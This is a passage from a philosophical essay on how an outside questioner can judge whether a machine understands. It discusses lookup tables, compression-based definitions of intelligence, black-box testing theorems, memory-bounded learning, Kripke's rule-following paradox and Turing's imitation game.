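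Yet if the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, and the man did it by consulting the same device once, Levesque would say that he wasn't adding. "Size matters", he writes. You can't tell from a single look-up how to deal with a third number. Levesque admits that saying the follower of Book B "knows how to add" is partly a courtesy, because the pamphlet as written covers only lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. People extend the courtesy because another page or so would make the pamphlet work for any list, whereas no extra page could do that for Book A.

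Levesque thinks no method, however devious, could produce the sums without either looking them up or adding. Once the table is too big to store, a procedure has to operate on the numbers piece by piece, and if it works for any list, people would call it addition, however odd it looked. He mentions a fast way of multiplying, discovered in 1962, that is very unlike the school method but is still plainly multiplication. His argument relies on how people would use the word and is not a proof, but it is hard to think of a counterexample.

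Finally, he returns from sums to Chinese. He argues that if nobody can fake twenty-number addition, it is ludicrous to suppose that anybody could fake unrestricted conversation, which is far more complex. This step is weaker than the rest of his argument. Unlike a sum, which has one right answer, a remark has many acceptable replies, including a joke or a change of subject, so a fake has more ways to pass.

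### What she can infer

None of this requires the questioner to open the box. Suppose that she knows four things about a system:

- It is self-contained, with no person or other machine helping it.
- It is no bigger than physics allows.
- The domain of possible questions is far larger than any store of that size could cover.
- It gives right answers to questions that its builders could not have foreseen.

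She can then conclude that it must compress, producing its many answers from a description much shorter than a list of them. As McDermott reports, David Dowe and Alan Hájek proposed in the late 1990s that the Turing test should make this demand explicit by requiring programs to be of reasonable size. Stuart Shieber later estimated the most information that matter can store, and a section below covers his version of the argument.

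The questioner needs few questions to expose an incomplete table. Levesque considers a cut-down Book A that stores 10²⁰ of the 10²⁰⁰ sums and has no answer to the others. The chance that a randomly chosen sum is in the book is 1 in 10¹⁸⁰, so a single question almost certainly exposes it. Even a book that held half of all the sums, which would be impossible to make, would answer all of twenty random questions only about once in a million attempts.

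Her other limits matter more. She must be able to check the answers, which she can do with a pencil for sums but may not be able to do for advanced physics. She must also draw her questions from the whole domain, and people are bad at this. When asked to say something unexpected to a chatbot, many will ask about the weather or the meaning of life, and a table of a few thousand stock replies can handle both. The condition about outside help is also hard to check from a keyboard. Block mentions a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies to everything because a person at the other end is answering, and she couldn't infer from the radio's size whether that person was there.

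The inference fails in a small domain. Noughts and crosses has at most 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements of the board, and a phone can store the best move for each, so perfect play is no evidence that the phone's program understands anything about the game. Nor were correct answers evidence of understanding in the pupil who memorised the multiplication table. But domains quickly become too large to store. With the 20,000 characters used above, a store of 10²⁰ entries could cover every message of four characters but not every message of five.

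### Possible in principle

Block replies that the argument about size misses his point. He was refuting a definition, and one logically possible counterexample is enough for that, whether or not it fits into the universe. In case anyone insisted that it fit, he suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere and that creatures the size of electrons could do the recording. He seems to be right about the definition, but the questioner wants to know about the system in front of her, and in her universe that system can't be the table. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott cites, defend Turing in a similar way, saying that he offered the imitation game as a test for the actual world and never claimed that it would work in every possible one.

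The questioner should accept Block's second reply. Researchers in artificial intelligence might amend the definition of intelligence to mean replying sensibly without needing resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block answers that this concedes his point, because the amended definition is partly about what goes on inside the system. He is right, and the questioner cares about that too. She can use physics to learn a little about what goes on inside without looking.

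Block also thought a smaller machine might be enough. The programmers could restrict the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words. The machine would only need to do as well as real people, who misread questions, get bored and ramble. Block therefore imagined a few stored trees plus a "bag of tricks" like ELIZA's, a 1960s program that picked out key words and turned them into a psychiatrist's questions.

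McDermott replies that "one man's tricks are another man's trade". In his example, a judge types that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. A pure table needs separate branches for Pradeep, Fred and Michio, each containing every conversation that might follow. A programmer can merge the branches by storing the name in one place and fetching it when needed, but the program then has a general way of remembering names, which is a small piece of compression. To shrink 10¹⁷,⁵⁰⁰ nodes to a size that fits in a building, the programmer would need many such pieces and would have to work out how syntax, meaning and changes of topic interact, and by then it would be odd to call the result a lookup table.

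### Is the table really mindless?

Nearly everyone agrees with Block that a machine answering from a giant lookup table has no more intelligence than a toaster. McDermott thinks they agree too quickly, because they look at the trivial program that searches the table when they should consider the table as a whole. Searle's critics similarly objected that he looked at the man in the Chinese room when he should have considered the whole system.

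Roughly, McDermott asks us to suppose that a computer could model Aunt Bertha, or at least her beliefs and intentions, leaving conscious experience aside. If the model runs for only an hour, it can pass through only a finite number of states. Someone could lay out these states as a tree, with a branch for everything a questioner might type, and that tree is Block's machine. Mechanical rules for rewriting programs are enough to make the conversion. Compilers do something similar on a small scale when they speed up a program by writing out a loop as a list of steps. McDermott concludes that anyone who would credit the model with beliefs should credit the table with them too. He regards the table as an optimised Aunt Bertha with the same intelligence and a lifespan of an hour.

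McDermott rules out a table written by people who imagine each reply, as in Block's story, because the judge would then really be talking to those people after a delay. If actors prepare answers one remark ahead of the judge, the answers are clearly theirs. He argues that the answers are still theirs if they prepare two remarks ahead, or three, or the whole hour.

This seems to count against his own table as well. Something has to work out what Bertha would say at the end of a long conversation before her reply can be entered in the table. If working that out is thinking, the thinking happened when the table was made, and the table is a recording of it. McDermott could answer that rewriting a program is different from running it, but it isn't clear how different it can be when the rewriting has to produce every reply that running the program would.

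In any case, the table does badly in the structural sense. In a model of Aunt Bertha, her dislike of cats might be stored in one place and influence everything she says about them. In the table, each of the countless branches where cats come up has its own ready-made reply, and the machine would give that reply even if all the others were blank. McDermott may have shown that the table is not *clearly* without beliefs, but the table still doesn't get its answers right by capturing regularities during the conversation.

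### Short programs that may not understand

A system that compresses has something the table lacks, but that may not be enough for understanding. Block imagined a computer that starts from the position and velocity of every particle in your body and calculates how they will move, to predict what your fingers would type. It could do this for a decade with the same equipment, because it keeps solving the same equations. Block thought that when you do philosophy, this machine would be computing particle trajectories "so as to mimic your doing philosophy", rather than doing philosophy itself. He described similar machines that simulate your neurons or your psychology, but he called all three only "arguably" unintelligent and admitted that he had not made the full case.

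The example is much more persuasive about understanding in Searle's sense than in the structural sense, since a simulation of every particle in a brain presumably includes whatever structure the brain has. Still, if Block could be right, the questioner can infer compression from right answers, but not understanding.

Compression can also rely on the wrong regularity. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, calls compression "necessary but not sufficient" for understanding and gives the example of shortcut learning, in which a system relies on superficial features that happen to accompany the right answer in its training examples. A program might learn to recognise cows by the grass behind them. It would be far shorter than a list of all its pictures, and it would do well on thousands of new photographs taken on farms. It would fail if a questioner thought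 to show it a cow on a beach. A random sample of ordinary cases doesn't help her find this kind of failure, so she needs a guess about what the shortcut might be.

### Two definitions from 2026

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, turns the contrast between Book A and Book B into a formula. The "intelligence density" of a system is

log N / C

where N is the number of independent outputs that it can produce, and C is the length in bits of its full description, including all its stored data. Two outputs are independent if neither makes the other any easier to describe.

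A lookup table gets longer with every answer it holds, so its density falls towards zero as it grows. Choi estimates the density at about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ for a table of 100-word conversations. The school method of multiplication needs only the table of single-digit products and some rules for carrying, which Choi estimates at about 800 bits, however long the numbers are. Its density for two n-digit numbers is about 6.6n/800, which is 0.08 for ten digits and 8 for a thousand, and increases without limit. Choi says that a system *memorises* if its description has to grow with the number of its outputs, and *knows* a domain if its description stays fixed while the number of outputs grows without bound.

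Freeborn also excludes memorisation, but requires more than a short description. He argues that a system understands a property of a target, such as the shape of a planet's orbit, insofar as (1) it contains an adequate model of some aspect of the target, (2) the model tracks the property without memorising it, (3) stable links, which he calls bridge principles, connect the model's terms to the target, and (4) the system can use the model to derive facts about the property. He counts a model as compressing the data if the model, plus whatever it leaves unexplained, takes less space to write down than the raw data. Freeborn grants a little understanding to Tycho Brahe, who had accurate lists of where Mars had been, and more to Johannes Kepler, who could derive those positions from an ellipse.

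An adding circuit shows how much the two accounts differ. A 64-bit circuit uses a few hundred logic gates to give the right sum for about 3 × 10³⁸ pairs of numbers, which is very high compression. Choi nevertheless says that the circuit computes addition without knowing addition, because handling numbers twice as long takes about twice as many gates. Levesque's courtesy would presumably extend to the circuit, since an engineer can widen it by repeating the pattern, and Freeborn, who treats understanding as a matter of degree, could grant it some. Applied strictly, Choi's standard would also mean that no person or computer knows addition, because none can handle numbers of unlimited length. Choi calls unlimited length an idealisation and accepts a sufficiently large domain in practice.

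Choi and Freeborn also differ over truth. Choi's density doesn't depend on whether the outputs are correct, so a system that confidently produces endless varied mistakes can score highly, and correctness must be added as a separate requirement. Freeborn doesn't count a model as understanding at all if it fails to track its target. Choi reserves the word "understanding" for the ability to build or change a procedure for a new domain, which Choi leaves for later work, and doesn't use it for what the formula measures. A calculator can therefore know multiplication, in Choi's sense, without understanding it.

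Choi is the more useful of the two for a questioner who is short of time, because "one probe past the stored range suffices" to expose a table. But she has to know roughly where the stored range ends, and she may have no idea if the system, like a language model, learnt from a vast amount of text that she has never seen.

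## A sealed machine and an observer with little memory

A questioner who doesn't know what a system has stored can't tell which of her questions are real tests. Since the 1950s, mathematicians have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which the observer presses buttons and watches lamps instead of holding a conversation. They ask how much an observer with few trials or little memory can find out about the rule inside a machine. They have proved results about whether the observer can identify the rule or predict what it will produce, but they don't address whether the machine understands anything.

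### One more press

The usual model is the finite-state machine. Lee and Yannakakis, in *Conformance Testing*, define it by finite sets of inputs, outputs, and internal states, along with two rules. For each state and input, one rule determines the next state and the other determines the output.

Turing's clicking wheel, for example, has three states, one for each position. The lever supplies the input and the lamp the output. An observer outside the case can sometimes work out the state by waiting. If the lamp is dark, she lets the wheel click once. If the lamp then lights, the wheel was one click away from lighting it. If the lamp stays dark, the wheel was two clicks away.

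Suppose a sealed box has one button and a lamp. An observer presses the button 1,000 times, and the lamp flashes green each time. A machine with a single state would produce this result, but so would a machine with 1,001 states that counts the presses and flashes red on press 1,001.

Edward Moore proved in 1956 that the problem is general. In the version that *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (2012) quotes, for any machine and any experiment on it, there are other machines that would have given the same results, though some further experiment would tell them apart from the original. The proof works by building the table of everything the observer saw into a larger machine, with extra states that her experiment never reached. *Building the Observer into the System* (2014) concludes that "the very next output from any black box can be a complete surprise".

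That is true, but Moore didn't show that a surprise is likely. He showed that the observer's confidence must rest partly on an assumption about the machine. The most useful assumption is a limit on the number of states. If she knows that the box has at most 1,000 states, her 1,000 green flashes prove that the lamp will always flash green, because by then the machine has passed through every state it can reach.

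### The combination lock

With more than one button, knowing the number of states may not help much. In *Testing, Optimization, and Games*, Yannakakis illustrates this with a combination lock, an example he credits to Moore. Such a lock might have two buttons and a lamp that lights only after someone enters a secret sequence of 40 presses. Each correct press moves the lock forward one state and a wrong press sends it back to the start, so it has 41 states. The observer knows all this except the sequence.

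She has 2⁴⁰ sequences to try, or about 1.1 × 10¹². At one sequence a second, she would need almost 35,000 years to try them all, and about half that on average to find the right one. The lamp stays dark whether she gets 39 presses right or none, so she can't tell when she is close. In general, a lock with n states and d buttons has dⁿ⁻¹ combinations.

The lock needs only six bits to record which state it is in and forty more to store the combination. The observer's brain is vastly more complex, but that doesn't help her, whereas with a screwdriver she could open the case and read the combination in a minute.

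A teacher would help too. Yannakakis describes a method due to Dana Angluin, in which the observer proposes a complete description of the machine, and a teacher either accepts it or supplies an input for which it is wrong. If the machine has a reset button, she can then identify it in a number of steps that grows only moderately with its size. For the lock, the teacher's correction would simply be the combination. (A later section considers weak questioners who get help from strong answerers.)

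It is also much easier to check a machine than to identify it from scratch. Suppose the observer has the maker's blueprint, combination included, and wants to know whether the sealed box matches it. Vasilevskii and Chow worked out how to do this for a machine with a reliable reset button, provided that the box has no more states than the blueprint and does not change during the test. For every state and every button, the observer does the following:

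1. She resets the machine and follows the blueprint's route to that state.
2. She presses the button and checks the output.
3. She enters a further sequence to which the correct next state would respond differently from some other state.
4. She starts again with another such sequence, until she has excluded every other state.

According to Lee and Yannakakis, the total number of presses is at most proportional to pn³, where p is the number of buttons and n the number of states, and some machines need that many. For the lock, pn³ is 2 × 41³, or about 138,000. At one press a second, that many presses would take about a day and a half, though the constant of proportionality might increase this to several days.

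The guarantee no longer holds if the box may contain extra states. Yannakakis notes that k extra states multiply the length of the test by dᵏ, where d is the number of buttons, because they could form a small combination lock of their own. With two buttons and twenty extra states, the test becomes about a million times longer, so one that took a day and a half would take about 4,600 years.

Locks are the worst case. Yannakakis says that a much shorter test is enough for "almost all" blueprints, with a length that grows only slightly faster than the number of states. But a device with one kilobyte of memory can have 2⁸¹⁹² states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, so no observer can check every transition of an ordinary computer from outside.

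A judge of competence doesn't need to find the lock's combination. If a machine answers at least 1 per cent of the questions in a domain wrongly, a random sample of 1,000 questions will miss all the errors at most about once in 23,000 attempts. The same sample would almost certainly miss the combination, but a machine that goes wrong on one input in 2⁴⁰ is reliable by any ordinary standard, unless somebody might enter that input on purpose. Moore's theorem therefore does little to weaken verdicts about competence, as long as the judge can sample the domain fairly and check the answers.

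Structure is harder to judge from outside. Lee and Yannakakis call two machines equivalent if no sequence of inputs could make their outputs differ. Every machine has a smallest equivalent, unique except for the names of its states. Even an experimenter with endless time could recover only this smallest machine, which may not be the one in the box. McDermott derives a lookup table from a model of Aunt Bertha, and the two would be equivalent for the hour that the conversation lasts. To tell them apart, the experimenter would need other evidence, such as the size of the box.

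### A panel of a thousand switches

Moore's experimenter runs out of trials. Other theorems concern an observer who runs out of memory.

A panel has n switches, some of which are live while the rest do nothing. A lamp lights whenever an odd number of live switches are up. Every second the panel changes to a new random setting, and the observer sees the setting and the lamp. She has to work out which switches are live. Computer scientists call this task parity learning.

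With three switches, she might see this:

- Switches 1 and 2 up: lamp on
- Switches 2 and 3 up: lamp on
- Switches 1, 2 and 3 up: lamp off

Adding switch 3 to switches 1 and 2 turned the lamp off, so switch 3 is live. Switches 2 and 3 together light the lamp, so switch 2 must be dead, since two live switches would cancel out. Switches 1 and 2 together also light the lamp, so switch 1 is live.

The same kind of reasoning, called Gaussian elimination, works for any number of switches. *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* (2017) states that, for n switches, the method needs about n + 1 samples and (n + 1)² bits of memory. For 1,000 switches, that is about seventeen minutes of watching and a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, which is smaller than a typical phone photo.

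An observer with much less memory needs far more time. In *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*, Raz (2016) proved that anyone with fewer than n²/25 bits of memory needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with n, the number of switches. For 1,000 switches, the threshold is 40,000 bits, or five kilobytes. An observer just below it has room for the 1,000-bit answer and about 39 samples, but she can't work out the answer from a practical number of samples.

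Stated more exactly, Raz's theorem covers any memory of cn² bits with c below 1/20. For each such c there is a positive α such that an observer who sees at most 2^(αn) samples names the live switches with probability at most proportional to 2^(−αn). The theorem doesn't give a value for α, so it describes how the difficulty grows with n but not how many samples a particular panel requires. At n = 1,000, the value matters a great deal. If α were 1/10, she would need more than 10³⁰ samples. If it were 1/100, the theorem would rule out success only with about a thousand samples or fewer, and even an observer with a perfect memory needs that many.

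Raz's proof counts the states that the observer's memory can be in. Each sample gives her an equation about the live switches. In a simple case, each memory state stands for a set of equations she has gathered. To reach a particular state that contains 200 independent equations about the 1,000 switches, she needs many samples that fit those equations, and a random sample hardly ever does. Her chance of reaching that state shrinks exponentially with n². A memory of cn² bits has only 2^(cn²) states, so if c is small enough, her total chance of reaching any such state is still tiny. The hard part was showing that no cleverer way of using the memory does much better.

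She can find the live switches with little more than n bits of memory if she has enough time. She guesses a set of live switches, checks it against new samples, and drops it as soon as a sample contradicts it. Each sample has a one-half chance of ruling out a wrong guess, so most wrong guesses fail quickly. But there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets, or about 10³⁰¹.

Raz's observer must take whatever settings the panel shows her. If she could set the switches herself, she would raise them one at a time and write down whether the lamp lit, which takes 1,000 trials and little more than 1,000 bits of memory. So a judge with a poor memory should, if possible, ask her own questions instead of listening to somebody else's.

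Rereading may also help. Raz points out that his observer can't go back to a sample unless she stored it, whereas the usual theory of computation lets a program consult its input any number of times, and nobody has proved bounds nearly as strong for that case. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) describes a result by Garg, Raz and Tal about an observer who may go through the samples twice. If her memory is much smaller than n^1.5 bits, she still needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the square root of n, which is a weaker bound than Raz's.

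Memory in these theorems includes notes, so a researcher with a laptop can easily store a million bits, but a person listening to a long conversation without a pen cannot. A later section covers how little people can keep in mind at once.

### Output that looks random

Raz turned his theorem into a code. Two people share a secret choice of live switches. For each bit of the message, they take a new random setting, which anyone may see, and use the state of the lamp to disguise the bit. Although the secret fits into 125 bytes when there are 1,000 switches, an eavesdropper with too little memory can't predict the lamp noticeably better than chance, even after watching it for a very long time.

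Nisan (1990), in *Pseudorandom generators for space-bounded computation*, had already shown how to stretch a random seed into R bits that seem random to any observer with S bits of memory. The seed needs only S log R bits, up to a constant factor. For an observer with 1,000 bits of memory and an output of a billion bits, S log R is about 30,000.

The seed is a random block and a set of randomly chosen scrambling rules. The generator outputs the block, followed by the block scrambled by rule 1. It then scrambles the original block by rule 2 and repeats the procedure on the result, which gives four blocks in all. Each further rule doubles the output, so twenty rules turn one block into about a million.

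The trick works because the observer can remember at most S bits about the first half of the output when she reaches the second. The block is much longer than that, so she still doesn't know most of it, and a scrambled version looks new to her. The same reasoning applies when each half is itself split in half.

The seed is short compared with the output but longer than the observer's memory, and someone with room for all of it could in principle recognise the pattern. Still, Nisan's result needs no unproved assumptions. Cryptographers also want generators that defeat any observer with limited time. They believe such generators exist, but nobody has proved it.

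A judge who sees only noise may therefore be looking at the output of a fairly short rule. Kolmogorov complexity, a standard measure of information, is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. By this measure the judge is wrong, because a billion bits from Nisan's generator contain little more information than the seed. But the measure doesn't describe what an observer with limited time can learn, because she can't be sure of finding the shortest program.

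Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that depends on the observer's computing power. Roughly, they choose the program within her limits that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the program and the details it leaves unexplained. They call the information in the program "epiplexity", the structure she can extract from the data. They call the rest "time-bounded entropy", the part she can't predict.

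Photographs of animals are high in epiplexity because an observer can learn a lot from them about shapes, fur and legs. Shuffling the pixels makes the photographs harder to predict but leaves almost nothing to learn. The output of a strong pseudorandom generator also looks random to an observer without the seed, even though it follows a rule.

A limited observer may also find structure that an unlimited one doesn't need. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to how many of their neighbours are alive. An observer with unlimited computing power could predict any future grid just by applying the rules, which fit into two sentences. An observer who can't compute that many steps does better by learning about the objects that emerge, such as the glider, a pattern of five cells that moves diagonally across the grid. Finzi and colleagues argue that a limited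 observer can therefore learn more structure than the rules contain. They make a similar point about AlphaZero, which started from the short rules of its games, played against itself, and became a large network that plays better than any person.

A judge of structural understanding has to decide which regularities a system should have captured. In the Game of Life, the rules and the gliders are at least two good candidates. One program may apply the rules exactly but have no internal trace of gliders, while another tracks gliders but gets the rules slightly wrong. A judge who looks for only one of these regularities will underrate the program that captured the other. Epiplexity doesn't settle which program understands more. Finzi and colleagues stress that it measures how much structure a model takes in, and doesn't guarantee that the structure will be useful for any particular task.

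### Must the judge be as complex as the machine?

The combination lock defeats an observer far more complex than itself. The economist Friedrich Hayek considered the reverse case, in which the observer is simpler. In *The Sensory Order* (1952), he argued that anything that classifies objects must have a more complex structure than the objects, and concluded that the human brain can never fully explain its own operations.

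Hayek supported this by counting. Suppose a machine sorts objects under ten headings, and each object either belongs under a heading or doesn't. Two objects can differ in at most ten ways, but there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible kinds of object, and the machine must be able to respond differently to each. In his simplest example, a machine sorts things by length and must have a response for many lengths, though each thing has only one.

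But Hayek measures the two sides differently. He compares the number of headings that apply to an object with the number of different responses the machine can give. Ten detectors with a lamp each can show all 1,024 combinations, yet they are not a very complex machine. Levesque's pamphlet on addition can handle 10²⁰⁰ different lists of numbers, nearly all of which would take more room to write out than its table of single-digit sums. A short procedure can have a huge range of responses, so Hayek's count doesn't show that the judge needs more parts, or a longer description, than the thing it judges.

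Hayek also conceded that people could have an "explanation of the principle" for the brain, just as they can know how clockwork works without being able to predict where the hands of a particular clock will be. He even allowed that they might use this explanation to build a machine that predicted what a brain would do. For many verdicts about understanding, a judge needs only the principle. The mechanic in Queloz and Beckmann's paper, for example, doesn't have to know the position of every molecule in the coolant.

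Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved a more careful result. His observer is a program that watches a sequence of zeros and ones and guesses each next digit. It learns the sequence if, from some point on, it is always right. Legg measured the complexity of both the observer and the sequence by the length of the shortest program that produces each. He showed that any program that can learn every sequence up to complexity n must itself have a complexity of at least about n, even if it has unlimited time, storage and data.

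The proof constructs a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of the predictor's prediction, so the predictor is wrong every time. A program for this sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and an instruction to reverse its predictions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence. For example, a predictor that starts with 0 and afterwards always predicts that the last digit will repeat gets every digit of the simple alternating sequence 101010… wrong.

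Unlike Hayek, Legg is talking about a whole class of sequences. He also showed that a simple predictor can learn some sequences that are far more complex than itself. If a random string of a million digits repeats forever, the sequence's complexity is about a million bits, but a short program that looks for repetition will eventually predict every digit correctly. A judge can therefore be much simpler than a particular machine and still predict it, but a simple judge can't learn to predict every machine up to a high level of complexity.

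This limit applies to prediction, and judging often requires less than that. A club chess player can't predict a grandmaster's moves, because if she could, she would play as well as the grandmaster. But she can judge competence, because results in chess are easy to check. She knows the rules and can see who gives checkmate, so after fifty games she can say with some confidence which of two grandmasters is stronger.

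Hayek believed that people would always have to describe minds in mental terms, even if minds were in some ultimate sense "nothing but" physical processes. He called this a practical dualism and attributed it to the limits of human minds rather than to any objective difference between the mental and the physical. On Searle's view, even an observer who found the lock's combination, the live switches and the seed of the generator would have learnt nothing about intrinsic understanding.

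## Whether there is a fact for the judge to find

The combination lock has a combination and the panel has live switches, whether or not an observer can discover them. It is less clear that there is an equally definite fact about whether a system understands. One argument implies that even an ideal judge would find no such fact. On some other views, there is a fact, but it depends partly on the judges.

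### Plus or quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the American philosopher Saul Kripke asks what makes it true that someone who uses the word "plus" means addition. Suppose that Jones has never added a number as large as 57. (Everyone has some such limit, as Jackman, in *Answering Kripke’s Skeptic*, notes, so the particular number doesn't matter.) Someone now asks her for 68 plus 57, and she answers 125. Kripke imagines a sceptic who suggests that she should have answered 5, because by "plus" she has always meant *quus*:

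x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Plus and quus give the same result for all 3,249 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56. For example, 55 plus 55 and 55 quus 55 are both 110. Every answer Jones has ever given therefore fits both functions.

The problem Kripke's sceptic raises would remain even if the judge had no limits. This distinguishes it from Moore's theorem about sealed machines, where the experimenter stands outside the box and some further experiment would always tell her machine from a given rival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic grants the judge perfect memory, faultless reasoning and access to all the relevant facts about Jones's mind and behaviour. If the judge still can't say what makes Jones mean plus, the sceptic argues, then nothing does.

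Kripke called the suggestion about quus "absolutely wild", but it isn't logically impossible, so some fact about Jones ought to rule it out. An obvious candidate is a rule she learnt as a child: to add two numbers, count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the lot. But she has only ever counted small heaps. Perhaps by "count" she meant "quount", which is the same as counting unless one of the original heaps had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. A further rule to explain "count" would use words that the sceptic could reinterpret too.

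A mental image or a special feeling doesn't help either. Even if Jones had the same distinctive feeling whenever she added, it wouldn't determine what answer she should give for 68 and 57. Plus is simpler than quus, but Kripke thought simplicity was irrelevant, because it can help a judge choose between two guesses about a fact, and the sceptic denies that there is such a fact.

The problem also arises outside arithmetic. Perhaps by "green" Jones has always meant "grue", which applies to things that are green before a certain date and blue afterwards. The problem applies to the present too, because if nothing made it true that she meant plus yesterday, nothing makes it true that she means plus today.

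### What Jones would have said

Many philosophers answer that the missing fact is a disposition. Nobody had ever asked Jones for 68 plus 57, but if someone had, she would have said 125. Similarly, a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

The first problem is that addition covers infinitely many numbers, and some are so long that Jones would die before she finished reading them, so there is no answer that she would give. The sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those numbers, and then her dispositions fit both. Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary objects also have dispositions for situations they would never reach. A glass on Earth is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass could break on Alpha Centauri while remaining an ordinary glass, whereas Jones might need a brain the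 size of the universe to add the longest numbers. What she would do with such a brain doesn't show what she is disposed to do now, just as being able to beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with it wouldn't show that she has the makings of a world champion.

The second trouble is explaining error. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry, so he answers 28 when adding 19 and 19. People would say he is wrong. But if his dispositions to answer determine which operation he means, then 28 is correct for that operation, and he never makes a mistake. A defender of this view can say that only the answers Smith would give in good conditions count, but must then describe those conditions without defining them as the ones in which he answers correctly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jared Warren, who offers a solution, concedes that the problem about long numbers can be solved only by solving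 the one about error.

Kripke also objected more generally that a disposition is only a fact about what Jones *would* say, whereas if she means plus, 125 is what she *should* say. Philosophers still disagree about whether meaning involves a "should" of this kind.

These troubles affect machines too. An eight-digit pocket calculator asked for 99,999,999 plus 1 will typically show an error sign. It could be described as adding with too small a display, or as correctly computing a function whose value at that point is an error sign, and its circuits are the same on either description. An engineer would say that it adds, because its designers meant it to, but then a judge would have to find out what the designers meant by "add".

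In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) mentions a related case in which two people agree exactly on what a device will do but disagree about which of its outputs are errors, because each takes it for a different Turing machine (an idealised computer defined by its table of rules). Dennett thinks the question of which machine it really is has no answer.

None of this does much to weaken a judgement that the machine is competent. A questioner who asks for sums can check whether the answers are what *she* calls sums, and if the machine differs from her only on numbers that nobody could write down, she will never get an answer she considers wrong. It does weaken the further claim that the machine follows her rule rather than another rule that happens to give the same answers. Levesque thought it was partly a courtesy to say that the man with the addition pamphlet can add, and Kripke's sceptic would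 say the same about anyone who is said to add.

### Agreement with other people

Kripke rejected the conclusion that nobody means anything, calling it "insane and intolerable", and on Wittgenstein's behalf he offered what he called a sceptical solution. On this account, no fact of the kind the sceptic wanted exists, but people are still entitled to say that Jones means addition if her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in simple cases, and if her mistakes look like slips in the same procedure. If she were asked for 68 + 57, an answer of 126 would count as such a slip, but 5 would be too bizarre.

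The practice is useful because someone who wants five apples needs to know which grocers will go on counting as she does. It also requires very little of the judge, since anybody who can add can check a few of Jones's sums. But the judge must share the practice, because on this view there is no standard outside it for Jones's answers to meet.

Kripke did not simply move the missing fact from Jones to her neighbours. They are finite too, and could all make the same mistake, so the sceptic could ask what *they* mean by "plus".

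Boghossian raised a deeper objection, that the sceptical solution can't stop the idea of meaning from vanishing. If no statement about following a rule is ever true, it can't be true that people follow Kripke's rule for when to say "Jones means addition". This objection seems strong if Kripke's solution leaves no facts about meaning. George Wilson took Kripke to reject only the idea that speakers pick out a standard in advance which settles every later case. Wilson thought that what people mean gets settled "only over the course of time". If he is right, a judge who corrects Jones is helping to settle what the word means as well as reporting on her.

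### One machine, two judges

In "Intelligent Machinery", a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Turing observed that whether people regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. If they can explain and predict what it does, they have little temptation to think it intelligent. One person may therefore consider an object intelligent while another, who has found out its rules, does not.

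Turing proposed a small experiment with his chess-playing paper machine. A and C are rather poor players, and B works the machine by hand. C sits in a separate room and plays either A or the machine, while someone passes the moves between them. Turing thought C might find it quite difficult to tell which he was playing, and said he had tried a less tidy version himself. He reported that playing against a paper machine gives "a definite feeling that one is pitting one's ...". B is unlikely to share that feeling, having looked up and worked out every move.

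The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum made a similar remark in his 1966 paper on ELIZA, a key-word program. If the user typed "It seems that you hate me", ELIZA found the words "you" and "me", took whatever stood between them and asked, "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum wrote that a program loses its magic once someone explains it plainly enough. The observer thinks "I could have written that" and starts to see the program as a curio instead of as something intelligent.

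An observer might think less of a program's understanding after learning how it works, for two reasons. One is that the explanation reveals a weakness. Anyone who knows ELIZA's rule can see that it would handle a nonsense verb exactly as it handles "hate", and can type one in to check. This discovery about ELIZA should lower the observer's opinion of what the program understands. The other reason is that any process may look dull once somebody has divided it into small steps. That would be equally true of a superb chess program, and perhaps of a human brain if neuroscientists could explain one.

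In a 1952 radio discussion, Turing complained that people see how a machine does something, find the method "really rather base", and refuse to call it thinking. A judge who has just learnt how a system works should therefore ask whether the explanation predicts any failures she hadn't expected. If it doesn't, her disappointment with the method isn't evidence that the system lacks understanding.

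### Intelligence as it appears

Turing called the last part of his report "Intelligence as an emotional concept". The philosopher Diane Proudfoot takes the phrase seriously and reads Turing as holding that intelligence is response-dependent, as some philosophers think colour is. On that view of colour, a thing is red if it looks red to normal people in normal light. Similarly, on Proudfoot's reading, a computer is intelligent if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in a game that allows questions on any subject. She adds that this condition is sufficient but not necessary, because Turing accepted that an intelligent machine might fail his test.

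This explains why the imitation game includes a hidden human rival and deception, and why Turing asked how often the interrogator would decide wrongly. If he had only wanted to test the machine's behaviour, he could have set it a list of tasks. It also explains how he could replace "Can machines think?" with a question about a party game. The two questions seem unrelated unless appearing to think in the right conditions is enough for thinking. The words "in the actual world" exclude the giant lookup table, which Turing discussed with the mathematician Max Newman in 1952.

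Other readers of Turing disagree. Peter Millican suggests that Turing was warning against prejudice, so people should try to overcome their emotional responses rather than rely on them. Bernardo Gonçalves objects that if appearances count, an engineer should build a machine to deceive people and not bother to make it learn, and that mere parrots would pass. Proudfoot answers that the game has safeguards against this. The interrogator can compare the machine with a real person. In the early years of the Loebner contest, an annual chatbot competition, judges so disliked being fooled that they preferred to mistake a person for a machine.

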